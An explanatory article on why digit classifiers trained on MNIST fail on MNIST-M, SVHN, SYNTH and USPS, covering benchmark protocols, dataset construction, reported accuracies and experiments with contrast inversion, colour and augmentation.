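# Domain generalisation from MNIST to MNIST-M, SVHN and SYNTH: why digit classifiers fail on shifted images and what helps

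## What does it mean to train on MNIST and test on other digits?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black, that researchers have used since the 1990s to train and test image recognition programs. A program trained on MNIST correctly identifies more than 99% of new MNIST digits, but it does far worse on digits from elsewhere, such as house numbers in street photographs. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) report accuracy below 75% on coloured and street digits. Domain generalisation is the study of such failures and of training methods that avoid them.

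Training on MNIST and testing on other digits is a simplified version of a practical problem. In *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trace the first formal statement of the problem to a 2011 study of blood tests. A classifier trained to sort cells from past patients did badly on new patients, and no laboratory could collect each new patient's data in advance.

### Classifiers, loss and accuracy

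An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, which for digits is 0 to 9. A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. The function has many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them using images labelled with the correct digit.

Before it returns a label, the classifier computes ten scores $s_0, \dots, s_9$, one per digit. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

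$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. During training, a second formula, the loss, measures how bad that answer is. The usual choice for digits is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for an image with true label $y$. If the classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the loss for a confident mistake is some forty times that for a confident correct answer. Each training step takes a handful of images, calculates which small change to each weight would lower their average loss, and makes that change. The process then repeats with more images.

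What one would like to lower is the expected loss over every image that the same source could produce. Nobody has all those images, so training lowers the average over the $n$ images at hand:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the loss, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th image and its label. Like most papers in the field, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this average the empirical risk. Standard training minimises it with no special method added, and papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

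Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. A program that picks one of the ten digits at random scores 10% on average, whatever the mix of digits in the test, so an accuracy of 30% is only 20 percentage points better than guessing.

### The network

Nearly all the work on these digits uses a small convolutional network. Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small square of weights that slides across the image and gives a high value wherever the pixels match a pattern, such as a vertical edge. A pooling layer then shrinks the resulting maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block of four, so that moving a stroke by a pixel changes them little. A second round of filters and pooling on the shrunken maps responds to larger shapes. Fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, then combine the results into the ten scores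 for the softmax.

The alternative is to flatten the image into a list of pixels and use fully connected layers throughout. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this discards the spatial arrangement of the pixels, while convolution keeps it and needs far fewer weights. A 5 by 5 filter on a colour image has 75 weights, usually plus one constant, whereas connecting every value of a 32 by 32 colour image to just one hundred units takes 307,200. LeNet, the best-known early convolutional network, was later used to process deposits in cash machines.

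The training images determine whether a filter responds to a digit's shape or to its brightness or background, because nothing in this design makes it respond to shape.

### Domains and the assumption that fails

A domain, in everyday terms, is a collection of images that share a source and a look. Zhou and colleagues give the formal version: a domain is a joint probability distribution over images and labels, which fixes how often each image occurs and with which label. The source set is the one a model trains on, here MNIST. A shifted set has the same ten labels and a different look, and serves only for testing. (Papers often say "target domain" for the latter.)

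Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test images are independent draws from one distribution. MNIST satisfies this by design, since its makers mixed digits written by census workers with digits written by high-school students. They had reason to mix them, because classifiers trained only on the census workers' digits made under 1% errors on that group's digits but about 10% on the students'. High accuracy on MNIST's test images is therefore evidence of accuracy on more images of the same kind, and the theory gives no guarantee for other images.

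For any other distribution $\mathcal{D}_e$, Gokhale and colleagues write the accuracy of a trained classifier $f^*$ as an expectation:

$$\text{acc}_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_e}\big[\mathbb{I}(f^*(x) = y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the expectation is the classifier's accuracy on images from $\mathcal{D}_e$. In practice, one estimates it by averaging over a finite test set. Standard training lowers the average loss on the source distribution, but it includes no step to ensure that this also improves accuracy on $\mathcal{D}_e$.

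The digit sets differ only in how the images look, and a 3 is labelled 3 in all of them. A single classifier could in principle be right on every set, so a low score cannot come from labels meaning different things in different sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to Colored MNIST as a benchmark where the domain also changes the relation between image and label.

### What each setting allows in training

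Three research settings use these digit sets but differ in what a method may use before the test. In the table, SVHN, the street-number set, is the example of a shifted set.

| Setting | Labelled images in training | Unlabelled images in training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | MNIST | none | new MNIST digits |
| Domain adaptation | MNIST | SVHN | SVHN |
| Multi-source domain generalisation | MNIST, MNIST-M and SYNTH | none | SVHN |
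| Single-source domain generalisation | MNIST | none | SVHN, MNIST-M, SYNTH |

"Domain generalisation" without a qualifier usually means the multi-source kind, in which a method can compare several training domains and keep the patterns that hold in all of them. This comparison is impossible in the single-source case, such as training only on MNIST. Every MNIST digit sits on a black background, so the training data contain no evidence that the background is irrelevant. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, describes generating new domains artificially as the key to the single-source problem.

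Domain adaptation is easier than single-source generalisation because images from the shifted set are available during training, even if they have no labels. A standard theoretical result bounds the error on the shifted set by the sum of the error on the source set, half a measure of the distance between the two distributions, and a constant that does not depend on the particular classifier. In domain adaptation, researchers can use images from both sets to estimate the distance and train the network to reduce it, whereas in single-source generalisation they cannot compute it until training is over.

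Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, built a method on this idea and tested it on MNIST-M, which they made by blending MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs. Half of each training batch was labelled MNIST and half was unlabelled MNIST-M. A second branch of the network predicted which set each image came from, and training adjusted the shared features to make that branch fail. The method raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 57.5% to 81.5%. A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images reached 98.9%, so training with unlabelled images closed a little over half of the gap. The method brought no improvement when SVHN replaced MNIST-M.

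In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) started with a network trained on MNIST that scored 36.6% on SVHN. Training it further on seventy labelled SVHN images, seven per digit, raised its score to 56.3%. Such a large gain from so few images is a good reason to enforce the single-source rule strictly. The rule also forbids test-domain selection, which means using accuracy on the shifted sets to choose settings or which saved version of a network to report.

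Published figures are comparable only if they share the same setting and the same direction of transfer. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), for example, reports results on MNIST, SVHN and USPS (a set of handwritten digits from American mail), but it tests only SVHN to MNIST, MNIST to USPS and USPS to MNIST, not MNIST to SVHN. Ganin and Lempitsky expected SVHN to MNIST to be easier than MNIST to SVHN because SVHN is the more varied training set, and their results confirmed this.

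### The MNIST-10k protocol

The usual single-source test on digits comes from *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* by Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), who used it to evaluate a method that trains on images altered to be difficult. They were motivated by the case of a robot or car whose working conditions become known only after deployment.

1. Take 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Volpi and colleagues give only the number; Qiao and colleagues specify the first 10,000.
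2. Enlarge each image from 28 by 28 to 32 by 32 pixels and copy its one grey channel into three, so that it has the same shape as a colour photograph. The three channels are identical, which means that the network meets no colour at all in standard training.
3. Build a network in the order conv-pool-conv-pool-fc-fc-softmax: two rounds of filters and pooling, two fully connected layers, and the softmax.
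4. Train it with Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes that scales the step for each weight separately. Each step uses a batch of 32 images, and the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, is 0.0001. Qiao and colleagues run 10,000 steps, or 32 passes through the data.
5. Without any further adjustment, measure accuracy on the test images of MNIST-M, SVHN, SYNTH (digits drawn in computer fonts) and USPS.

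Papers normally report the four accuracies and their average. USPS closely resembles MNIST, which raises the average. Qiao and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for standard training, but without USPS it would be 40.1%.

Researchers still use the protocol, with variations. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) keeps the set-up and adds a test on artificially corrupted MNIST images. In *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), Heidari, Zhang and colleagues train for 50 passes and lower the learning rate halfway through. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) keeps the first 10,000 images but replaces the convolutional network with three fully connected layers, a large change for an image classifier. The name LeNet is also used loosely. Heidari and colleagues, like others, call their network LeNet, but the 1998 LeNet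 had about 60,000 weights, while the network of Qiao and colleagues has 4.54 million, or roughly 450 for every training image.

The MNIST-10k protocol uses only 10,000 of the 60,000 available training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz criticised a similar practice in Rotated MNIST, a related benchmark that usually draws on only 1,000 digits, arguing that an artificial shortage of training data makes the task harder in an unrealistic way. The objection also applies to MNIST-10k, though less strongly.

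### Why use so small a test?

Researchers use digits partly because a small network trains quickly on 10,000 small images, so they can repeat an experiment many times. Volpi and colleagues ran their method in 44 combinations of two settings and averaged at least ten training runs for each, which would take much more computing time with large photographs.

It also helps that the digit datasets share the same ten labels, because a classifier trained on one set can be scored directly on another. In some other benchmarks, the categories change between training and test. A system that recognises people across security cameras, for instance, has to deal with people who were absent from its training data.

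People can read nearly all of these images. Ganin and Lempitsky judged MNIST-M only slightly harder than MNIST for a human, and *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the MNIST-M digits as easy for people and much harder for a machine. Two people who read the USPS test images got about 2.5% of them wrong. SVHN is the roughest of the four, and when Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), programs were much worse than people at reading text in photographs. But the small convolutional network that Ganin and Lempitsky trained on labelled SVHN images reached 92.4%, so when a network trained on MNIST scores 30% on the same images, illegible pictures can explain only a small part of the loss.

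## What is in each digit set, and how far does accuracy fall?

The five digit sets differ in size, colour and origin. The USPS counts in the table come from *Generate To Adapt* (2017), and the other counts come from *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

| Set | Origin | Training images | Test images | Original size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
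| MNIST | handwriting | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28 by 28 | grey |
| USPS | handwriting on mail | 7,291 | 2,007 | 16 by 16 | grey |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits blended with photographs | 59,001 | 9,001 | 32 by 32 | colour |
| SVHN | house numbers in Google Street View | 73,257 | 26,032 | 32 by 32 | colour |
| SYNTH | Windows fonts | 500,000 in all | (within the total) | 32 by 32 | colour |

### Handwriting: MNIST and USPS

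Each MNIST image contains one digit, scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in a frame of 28 by 28. A network trained on MNIST is therefore trained only on single, centred digits of about the same size, each with a black margin around it.

USPS digits are also light strokes on a dark background, but they are coarser and fill their frame. When images from both sets are enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels, a USPS digit can be 32 pixels tall, while an MNIST digit is about 23. These differences are small compared with those of the other sets, and *Generate To Adapt* treats transfer between MNIST and USPS as the easy case.

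The USPS test set is also by far the smallest. Papers usually give each shifted set equal weight when averaging accuracies, so one misread USPS digit lowers the average as much as thirteen misread SVHN digits.

### Street numbers: SVHN

SVHN images come from Google Street View, so they vary in typeface, material, lighting, viewing angle and sharpness. Some digits are lighter than their background and others are darker.

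SVHN images also contain pieces of other digits. To make each image, the box around a digit was extended to a square and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Most digits are taller than they are wide, and those in a house number sit side by side, so the square often includes part of the neighbouring digits. An image labelled 3 may show half of a 1 at its left edge and half of a 7 at its right, and only its central position marks the 3 as the digit to read. No MNIST image contains a second digit, so a network trained on MNIST has no chance to learn to ignore one.

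The ten digits are not equally common in SVHN. About a fifth of the test images (5,099 of 26,032) show a 1, so a program that always answered "1" would score 19.6%. That is a better baseline for judging a low SVHN score than the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Computer fonts: SYNTH

Ganin and Lempitsky made SYNTH as a training set for *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted to reproduce the common situation in which a developer trains a network on cheap artificial images and then applies it to real ones. They used SVHN for the real images. The single-source protocol instead uses SYNTH only for testing.

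Ganin and Lempitsky generated SYNTH by writing numbers of one, two or three digits in Windows fonts and varying the position, orientation, stroke colour, background colour and blur. Images of two- and three-digit numbers have neighbouring digits, as SVHN images do. Ganin and Lempitsky set the range of each variation by hand to make the images resemble SVHN, and they consider the structured clutter behind real house numbers the biggest remaining difference.

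SYNTH imitates SVHN, so the two are not independent tests. A method that suits street numbers will probably do well on both, and an average over MNIST-M, SVHN and SYNTH then counts that success twice.

### Photographic backgrounds: MNIST-M

For MNIST-M, Ganin and Lempitsky took their photo patches at random from BSDS500, a collection of 500 colour pictures assembled for research on finding outlines. The blend of digit and patch is an absolute difference:

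$$I^{\text{out}}_{ijk} = \left| I^{1}_{ijk} - I^{2}_{ijk} \right|$$

Here $I^1$ is the digit, $I^2$ is the photo patch, $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position, and $k$ is the colour channel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

Where the digit image is black, its value is 0 and the result is the photo, unchanged. Where it is white, the result is 255 minus the photo, which is the photo's negative. An MNIST-M digit is therefore a digit-shaped region in which the photograph has its colours inverted. How it looks depends on what lies beneath it:

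| Value of the photo patch | Background in the result | Stroke in the result | Stroke against background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 brighter, as in MNIST |
| 60 | 60 | 195 | 135 brighter |
| 128 | 128 | 127 | 1 darker, almost invisible |
| 200 | 200 | 55 | 145 darker |

Contrast polarity is whether a digit is brighter or darker than its background. In MNIST the digit is always brighter. In MNIST-M it is brighter over dark parts of a photo and darker over light parts, so a stroke that crosses from a dark part to a light part changes polarity.

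For a patch of value $p$, the stroke differs from its surroundings by $|255 - 2p|$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near the middle of the range. If patch values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, half would make the stroke brighter than its surroundings and half would make it darker, and about a fifth would give a difference below 50.

The formula applies to each channel separately, so a stroke can be brighter than its background in one channel and darker in another. For example, over a blue patch with red at 60, green at 128 and blue at 200, the stroke is a brownish orange with red at 195, green at 127 and blue at 55. The stroke stands out clearly to the eye, though the average of the three channels hardly changes (129 for the patch, 126 for the stroke).

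MNIST strokes have soft edges, with grey pixels between the white and the black. In MNIST-M, an edge pixel turns nearly black if its value is close to that of the patch behind it. For example, a grey pixel of 128 over a patch pixel of 128 becomes 0. Many MNIST-M digits therefore have a thin, broken dark outline that MNIST digits lack. This outline makes a digit easier to read where its interior has vanished into a mid-grey background.

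MNIST-M keeps MNIST's handwriting and digit positions and changes only the backgrounds and colours. It gives the cleanest comparison of the four shifted sets, because any accuracy a network loses between MNIST and MNIST-M must come from those changes.

### Accuracy after training on MNIST alone

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of standard training under the MNIST-10k protocol, as three papers report it.

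| Paper | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gokhale and colleagues | 98.40 | 58.09 | 33.85 | 45.94 | not tested |
| *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* | 98.40 | 58.87 | 33.41 | 42.43 | 79.27 |
| Heidari and colleagues | not given | 52.7 | 27.8 | 39.7 | 76.9 |

The network misclassifies about one in sixty new MNIST digits, more than four in ten MNIST-M digits, more than half of SYNTH digits, and about two in three SVHN digits. The SVHN scores are only 8 to 14 percentage points above the 19.6% accuracy of always answering "1".

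USPS digits are handwritten and grey, bright on dark, like those in MNIST. The network still misreads more than a fifth of them, so accuracy can fall by about twenty points without new colours or backgrounds. The same network does better on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST test images with fifteen kinds of artificial damage, where *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* reports an average accuracy of 88.2%.

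The rows differ by up to six points, which is not much given that the standard deviation over five training runs in the random-convolutions paper exceeds five points on both SVHN and SYNTH. The lowest row may have been taken from Qiao and colleagues' 2020 results rather than measured again. Its averages, with and without USPS, are identical to theirs, and it has no standard deviation, although Heidari and colleagues give one for their own method.

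### What a network can reach on the same images

Researchers often use the term "train-on-target ceiling" for the accuracy of a network trained on labelled images from the shifted set, because methods that don't use those labels rarely exceed it.

Ganin and Lempitsky published such ceilings in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues gave new figures for the same pairs of sets in a longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015; journal version 2016). The table shows both papers' figures in per cent. "No adaptation" means standard training on the first set of each pair and testing on the second.

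| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation, first version | Ceiling, first version | No adaptation, journal | Ceiling, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.5 | 98.9 | 52.3 | 96.0 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2 | 99.5 | 54.9 | 99.4 |
| SYNTH → SVHN | 86.7 | 92.4 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| MNIST → SVHN | not given | 92.4 | about 25 | 92.2 |

Both versions put the ceiling on MNIST-M at 96% or more, so illegible images explain even less of the loss there than on SVHN.

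The ceilings are somewhat high for judging results under the MNIST-10k protocol, because they come from training on far more than 10,000 images. Ganin and Lempitsky also used a larger network for SVHN than for MNIST-M. A small network trained on 10,000 labelled SVHN images would probably score below 92%, but not by as much as sixty points.

The two versions differ most on MNIST-M, where the journal figures are five points lower without adaptation and three points lower at the ceiling. The journal's MNIST-M column is also slightly inconsistent. Its accuracies imply that adaptation closed 56% of the gap between the unadapted accuracy and the ceiling, but the printed percentage is 52.9%. A starting accuracy of about 55% would fit the printed percentages better than the reported 52.3%. Still, the gap on MNIST-M is above forty points in both versions.

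### Why the direction matters

Between MNIST and SVHN, the drop in accuracy depends heavily on which set the network is trained on. A network trained on SVHN classifies 55% to 59% of MNIST images correctly, 40 to 45 points below the MNIST ceiling, while one trained on MNIST classifies about 25% of SVHN images correctly, 67 points below the SVHN ceiling.

Although transfer from SVHN is the easier direction, Ganin and Lempitsky found SVHN hard to learn from even without adaptation. The error stayed high for the first 150 passes through the data, and they did not gradually lower the learning rate as they usually did, because they feared the network would settle on a poor solution.

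They also looked at the features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a label. They plotted these with t-SNE, which draws each list as a point on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. The points for MNIST and SVHN images formed clearly separate groups in the network trained on MNIST, but mixed much more in the network trained on SVHN. Judged by these features, street numbers are unlike the MNIST network's training images, while clean digits on black are closer to the SVHN network's training images.

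That difference probably explains why their adaptation method worked in only one direction. Training with unlabelled MNIST images raised the SVHN-trained network's accuracy on MNIST from 59.2% to 71.1%, or from 54.9% to 73.9% in the journal version. Training with unlabelled SVHN images left the MNIST-trained network's accuracy on SVHN at about 25%. Subspace alignment, an older method that Ganin and colleagues tried for comparison, also failed from MNIST to SVHN, and they knew of no unsupervised method that worked.

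The method makes the features of the two sets hard to tell apart, but it has no labels to ensure that 3s from SVHN end up beside 3s from MNIST. If the network misclassifies most SVHN digits at first, it can align the two sets with the wrong digits matched. Heidari and colleagues later reached 70.1% on SVHN without using any SVHN images in training, so the result reflects a limit of the method rather than the task.

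SYNTH to SVHN is the mildest shift. A network trained only on SYNTH's computer-generated digits classified 86.7% of SVHN correctly, less than six points below a network trained on SVHN itself. Evidently, a network can learn to read street numbers without real photographs, and a program can generate most of the variety that matters for training.

Variety alone doesn't explain this, though. SYNTH has 500,000 images, and its makers adjusted it knowing what SVHN looks like, which the single-source rules don't allow for a method trained on MNIST. Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy on other digit sets, since a network trained on SVHN's very diverse photographs still misreads about four in ten MNIST digits, the plainest in the collection.

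### Digits-DG, the version with three training domains

Some papers report results on Digits-DG, a multi-source test that uses the same images but trains models on several digit sets. It came into use with two 2020 papers on generating artificial training domains, *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* and *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*. Because of the difference in training, its figures are not comparable with those of the MNIST-10k protocol, even though the sets have the same names.

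Digits-DG contains MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYNTH, but not USPS. According to *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2022), it has 600 randomly chosen images per digit from each domain, split 80/20 between training and validation. Each domain thus contributes 4,800 training and 1,200 validation images.

Researchers train a network on three of the four domains, 14,400 images in all, and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each domain has been left out once. Xu and Tian (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, choose the version of the network that does best on the validation images of the three training domains, then test it on every image of the fourth. This follows the rule against using the test domain to choose a model.

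The network also differs: it has four layers of 64 3-by-3 filters, each of which halves the image's width and height. A single layer then turns the remaining 256 values into ten scores. The network has about 115,000 weights, roughly a fortieth as many as the MNIST-10k network of Qiao and colleagues. Training takes 50 passes through the data in batches of 128. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and is divided by ten every 20 passes.

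The baseline for Digits-DG is standard training on the three available domains pooled. The table compares the accuracy Lv and colleagues list for it with the range across the three MNIST-only baselines above, all in per cent.

| Test set | Trained on MNIST only | Trained on the other three domains |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | (the training set) | 95.8 |
| MNIST-M | 52.7 to 58.9 | 58.8 |
| SVHN | 27.8 to 33.9 | 61.7 |
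| SYNTH | 39.7 to 45.9 | 78.6 |

Accuracy on SVHN is about twice as high as with training on MNIST alone, and accuracy on SYNTH is more than 30 points higher. Much of this gain probably comes from the resemblance between SVHN and SYNTH, since each is among the training domains when the other is the test set. The number of images also matters. A network trained on all of SYNTH reached 86.7% on SVHN, 25 points more than the Digits-DG baseline, which used only 4,800 SYNTH images and a much smaller network.

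On MNIST-M, by contrast, the two extra domains bring no visible gain. The network trains on MNIST's handwriting and on the coloured strokes and backgrounds of SVHN and SYNTH, yet it still misclassifies 41% of MNIST-M. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and Digits-DG has fewer than half as many MNIST images. Still, it suggests that training on other coloured digits does little to prepare a network for digits filled with an inverted photograph.

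The order of difficulty therefore depends on the training images. For a classifier trained on MNIST alone, SVHN is the hardest of the shifted sets by a wide margin. In Digits-DG, MNIST-M is the hardest for the baseline and for all eight special methods that Lv and colleagues compare. Their own method, which alters the look of training images and pushes the network towards features that stay the same, has the highest MNIST-M score of the group at 69.9%, but it scores 76.2% on SVHN.

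## Why does a network that reads clean digits fail on these images?

Street numbers in SVHN differ from MNIST digits in polarity, background, typeface and neighbouring digits all at once, so a low SVHN score doesn't show which difference caused the errors. Researchers have therefore changed one property of MNIST digits at a time.

### Inverted digits

The simplest change is to invert the image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each value $x$ becomes $1-x$, and a white digit on black becomes a black digit on white. The handwriting, the digit's position and the location of every edge stay the same.

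*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini et al., 2018) trained a network with six convolutional layers on ordinary MNIST and tested it on inverted digits. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini et al., 2017) had already tried the test on LeNet-5, the 1998 version of LeNet. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee et al., 2021) used it to compare an ordinary network with one modelled on the retina. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) used the network design of the MNIST-10k protocol but trained it on the whole MNIST training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

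| Network, trained on ordinary MNIST | Ordinary digits | Inverted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Volpi and Murino | 99.3 | 43.6 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017, LeNet-5 | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| Babaiee and colleagues, ordinary network | 99.1 | 29.0 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2018 | 99.5 | 28.3 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2017, LeNet-5 with shifted and mirrored copies | 99.3 | 12.4 |

Inversion alone costs at least 55 points, with no new colours, fonts or clutter. The ordinary scores are almost identical and give no hint of the inverted ones, which range from 12% to 44%. Even repeated runs of one design disagree: Babaiee and colleagues report a spread of ten points either way over six runs. (They describe MNIST as black on white, which is the wrong way round, but the test is the same in either direction.)

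The last row is the oddest. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training digits is a standard way to make a classifier more robust, but here it left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged and cut accuracy on inverted images by more than twenty points. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment several times with similar results.

People have little trouble with negatives. In the 2017 paper, ten volunteers sorted pictures of German traffic signs with 98.5% accuracy on ordinary colour images and 97.3% on the negatives. A network trained on the same signs fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. Nobody ran the human test on inverted digits, but there is no obvious reason why a black 7 on white paper should be harder for people to recognise than a negative of a road sign.

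Inversion reverses contrast polarity, but it also turns a mostly black picture into a mostly white one, because most of an MNIST image is background. The scores above measure the combined effect of both changes.

Reversed contrast could plausibly account for most of the accuracy lost on MNIST-M, whose strokes are inverted photographs and so may be lighter or darker than their surroundings. Suppose half of its digits were fully light on dark and a network read them as well as MNIST, while the other half were fully dark on light and it read them at 28% to 44%. Overall accuracy would be 63% to 71%, compared with the actual 53% to 59%. This estimate is rough, since one digit in the real images often contains both kinds of contrast. To handle both kinds, *Associative Domain Adaptation* inverted training digits at random in its MNIST to MNIST-M experiments, the only augmentation in that paper.

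### Repairing the failure

A convolutional network can learn to read an inverted digit from inverted images of other digits, which suggests that it can represent shape apart from brightness. Hosseini and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding inverted images of nine of the ten digits to the training set and testing on inverted images of the tenth, repeating this for each digit. The convolutional network read 97.7% of the inverted images of digits it had not been trained on in that form, up from 28.3%. A fully connected network read 0%.

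A score of 0% is far worse than guessing. This is probably because every training image with a white background shows one of nine digits, so the network can learn that a white background rules out the tenth. A network that follows this rule gets every test image wrong. The convolutional network scored 97.7% only with batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales each layer's inputs to a fixed mean and spread over the training batch. Without it, the network also followed the rule and scored 0%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to steadier inputs for the later layers, but they did not test that explanation. The usual MNIST-10k network does not include batch normalisation, so their result does not show that this network would generalise in the same way.

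Inverted letters can also teach a network to read inverted digits. notMNIST is a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. Adding these letters, both original and inverted, to a training set of ordinary MNIST digits raised accuracy on inverted MNIST digits from 29.1% to 99.8%. With only 10 to 100 inverted letters, accuracy dropped to 0%, but with 10,000 it reached 99%. When the training set instead included 10,000 inverted digits, the network recognised the classes missing from the inverted set better if that set covered eight classes than if it covered four. Adding images of random noise and their negatives left accuracy at about 30%.

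Babaiee and colleagues repaired the failure with no inverted images at all. They built two fixed filters into the network, imitating cells in the retina. The "on" filter gives a positive response to a spot lighter than its surroundings, and the "off" filter is the same grid of weights with every sign reversed. The weights in each filter add up to zero, so an evenly lit area produces no response, however bright it is. If $w$ is the on filter and $*$ stands for sliding it across the image, then

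$$w * (1-x) = -\,(w * x).$$

Inverting a digit exactly swaps its on and off responses. The network with both filters scored 93.9% on inverted digits, against 29.0% for the ordinary network and 35.7% for a network with only on filters.

The exchange of responses does not fully explain the gain. Each filter feeds its own branch, which has its own trained weights. Inverting the image gives each branch the other's usual input, but the design does not force the two branches to treat that input alike. Still, both repairs show that a small convolutional network can read digits in either polarity, and that training on ordinary MNIST does not push it to do so.

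### Colour, brightness level and texture

The MNIST-10k network is trained on images without colour, so colour is an obvious possible cause of its failures. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* includes three simple controls that help test this. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Change to the images | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS |
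|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.9 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 79.3 |
| greyscale | 58.4 | 36.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
| colour jitter | 62.7 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 79.2 |
| band-pass filter | 70.2 | 48.3 | 57.2 | 78.6 |

The greyscale control removes colour from both the training and the test images. Accuracy hardly changes, although it should rise sharply if unfamiliar hues were the main problem. The gain on SVHN is under three points, well within the variation between runs of the untreated network. Greyscale conversion also weakens the contrast of digits that differ from their background mainly in hue, as some MNIST-M digits do. This could hide a small benefit from removing colour, but probably not a large one.

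Colour jitter randomly varies the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images. Saturation has no effect on grey digits, so in practice the jitter makes the strokes brighter or dimmer, but never darker than their background. The modest gain of four to six points is about what one would expect if much of the problem is that some test digits are darker than their background.

The band-pass control adds training images passed through a fixed 3 by 3 filter, a Laplacian of Gaussian, which responds where brightness changes and gives almost nothing in even areas. A filtered digit is an outline that doesn't show whether the background was black or white. Adding these images raises accuracy by 11 to 15 points on the three coloured sets, which suggests that dependence on absolute brightness does real harm. Two problems remain, because the filter's response still changes sign when contrast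 reverses and it keeps every edge in the background. Accuracy on MNIST-M stays more than 25 points below what a network trained on that set can reach.

A further experiment in the same paper recolours each training digit at random while leaving every pixel in its place. Since the three channels of an MNIST image are identical, this amounts to multiplying the digit by one random number per channel. The number is negative half the time, which makes the stroke darker than its background in that channel. Recolouring half of the training images raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 58.9% to 85.2% and on SVHN from 33.4% to 56.0%, but on USPS only from 79.3% to 80.3%. Together with the greyscale result, this suggests that brightness and its reversal matter more than hue, though random recolouring varies polarity, contrast and colour together and so cannot separate their effects.

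Papers in this field use "texture" loosely, and the random-convolutions paper includes colour in it. MNIST has no texture in the narrower sense of fine surface pattern. Its only edges are those of the digit, so a network can treat every edge as part of a digit and still be right throughout training. On MNIST-M and SVHN, a network that does this mixes the outlines of leaves, bricks and door frames with those of the digit.

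### Do intensity flips decide the transfer from MNIST to SVHN?

The best evidence on street numbers (SVHN) comes from domain adaptation. In *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017) trained two copies of a network, a student that learns from labelled MNIST digits and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two copies also receive differently altered versions of each unlabelled SVHN image, and training penalises the student when it disagrees with the teacher.

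French and colleagues tried several sets of image changes, with and without the SVHN images. All figures are accuracies on SVHN in per cent.

| Image changes | Labelled MNIST only | With unlabelled SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| noise | 25.4 | 33.9 |
| shifts of up to two pixels | 24.9 | 34.2 |
| shifts, stretching and slanting | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| the same, plus flips, scaling and offsets of intensity | 62.0 | 97.0 |

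An intensity flip is the inversion described above, applied at random. Scaling multiplies the pixel values by a number between 0.25 and 1.5, and an offset adds a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Together, the three changes raised adaptation accuracy from 37.5% to 97.0%, close to the 97.2% of a network trained on labelled SVHN with the same changes.

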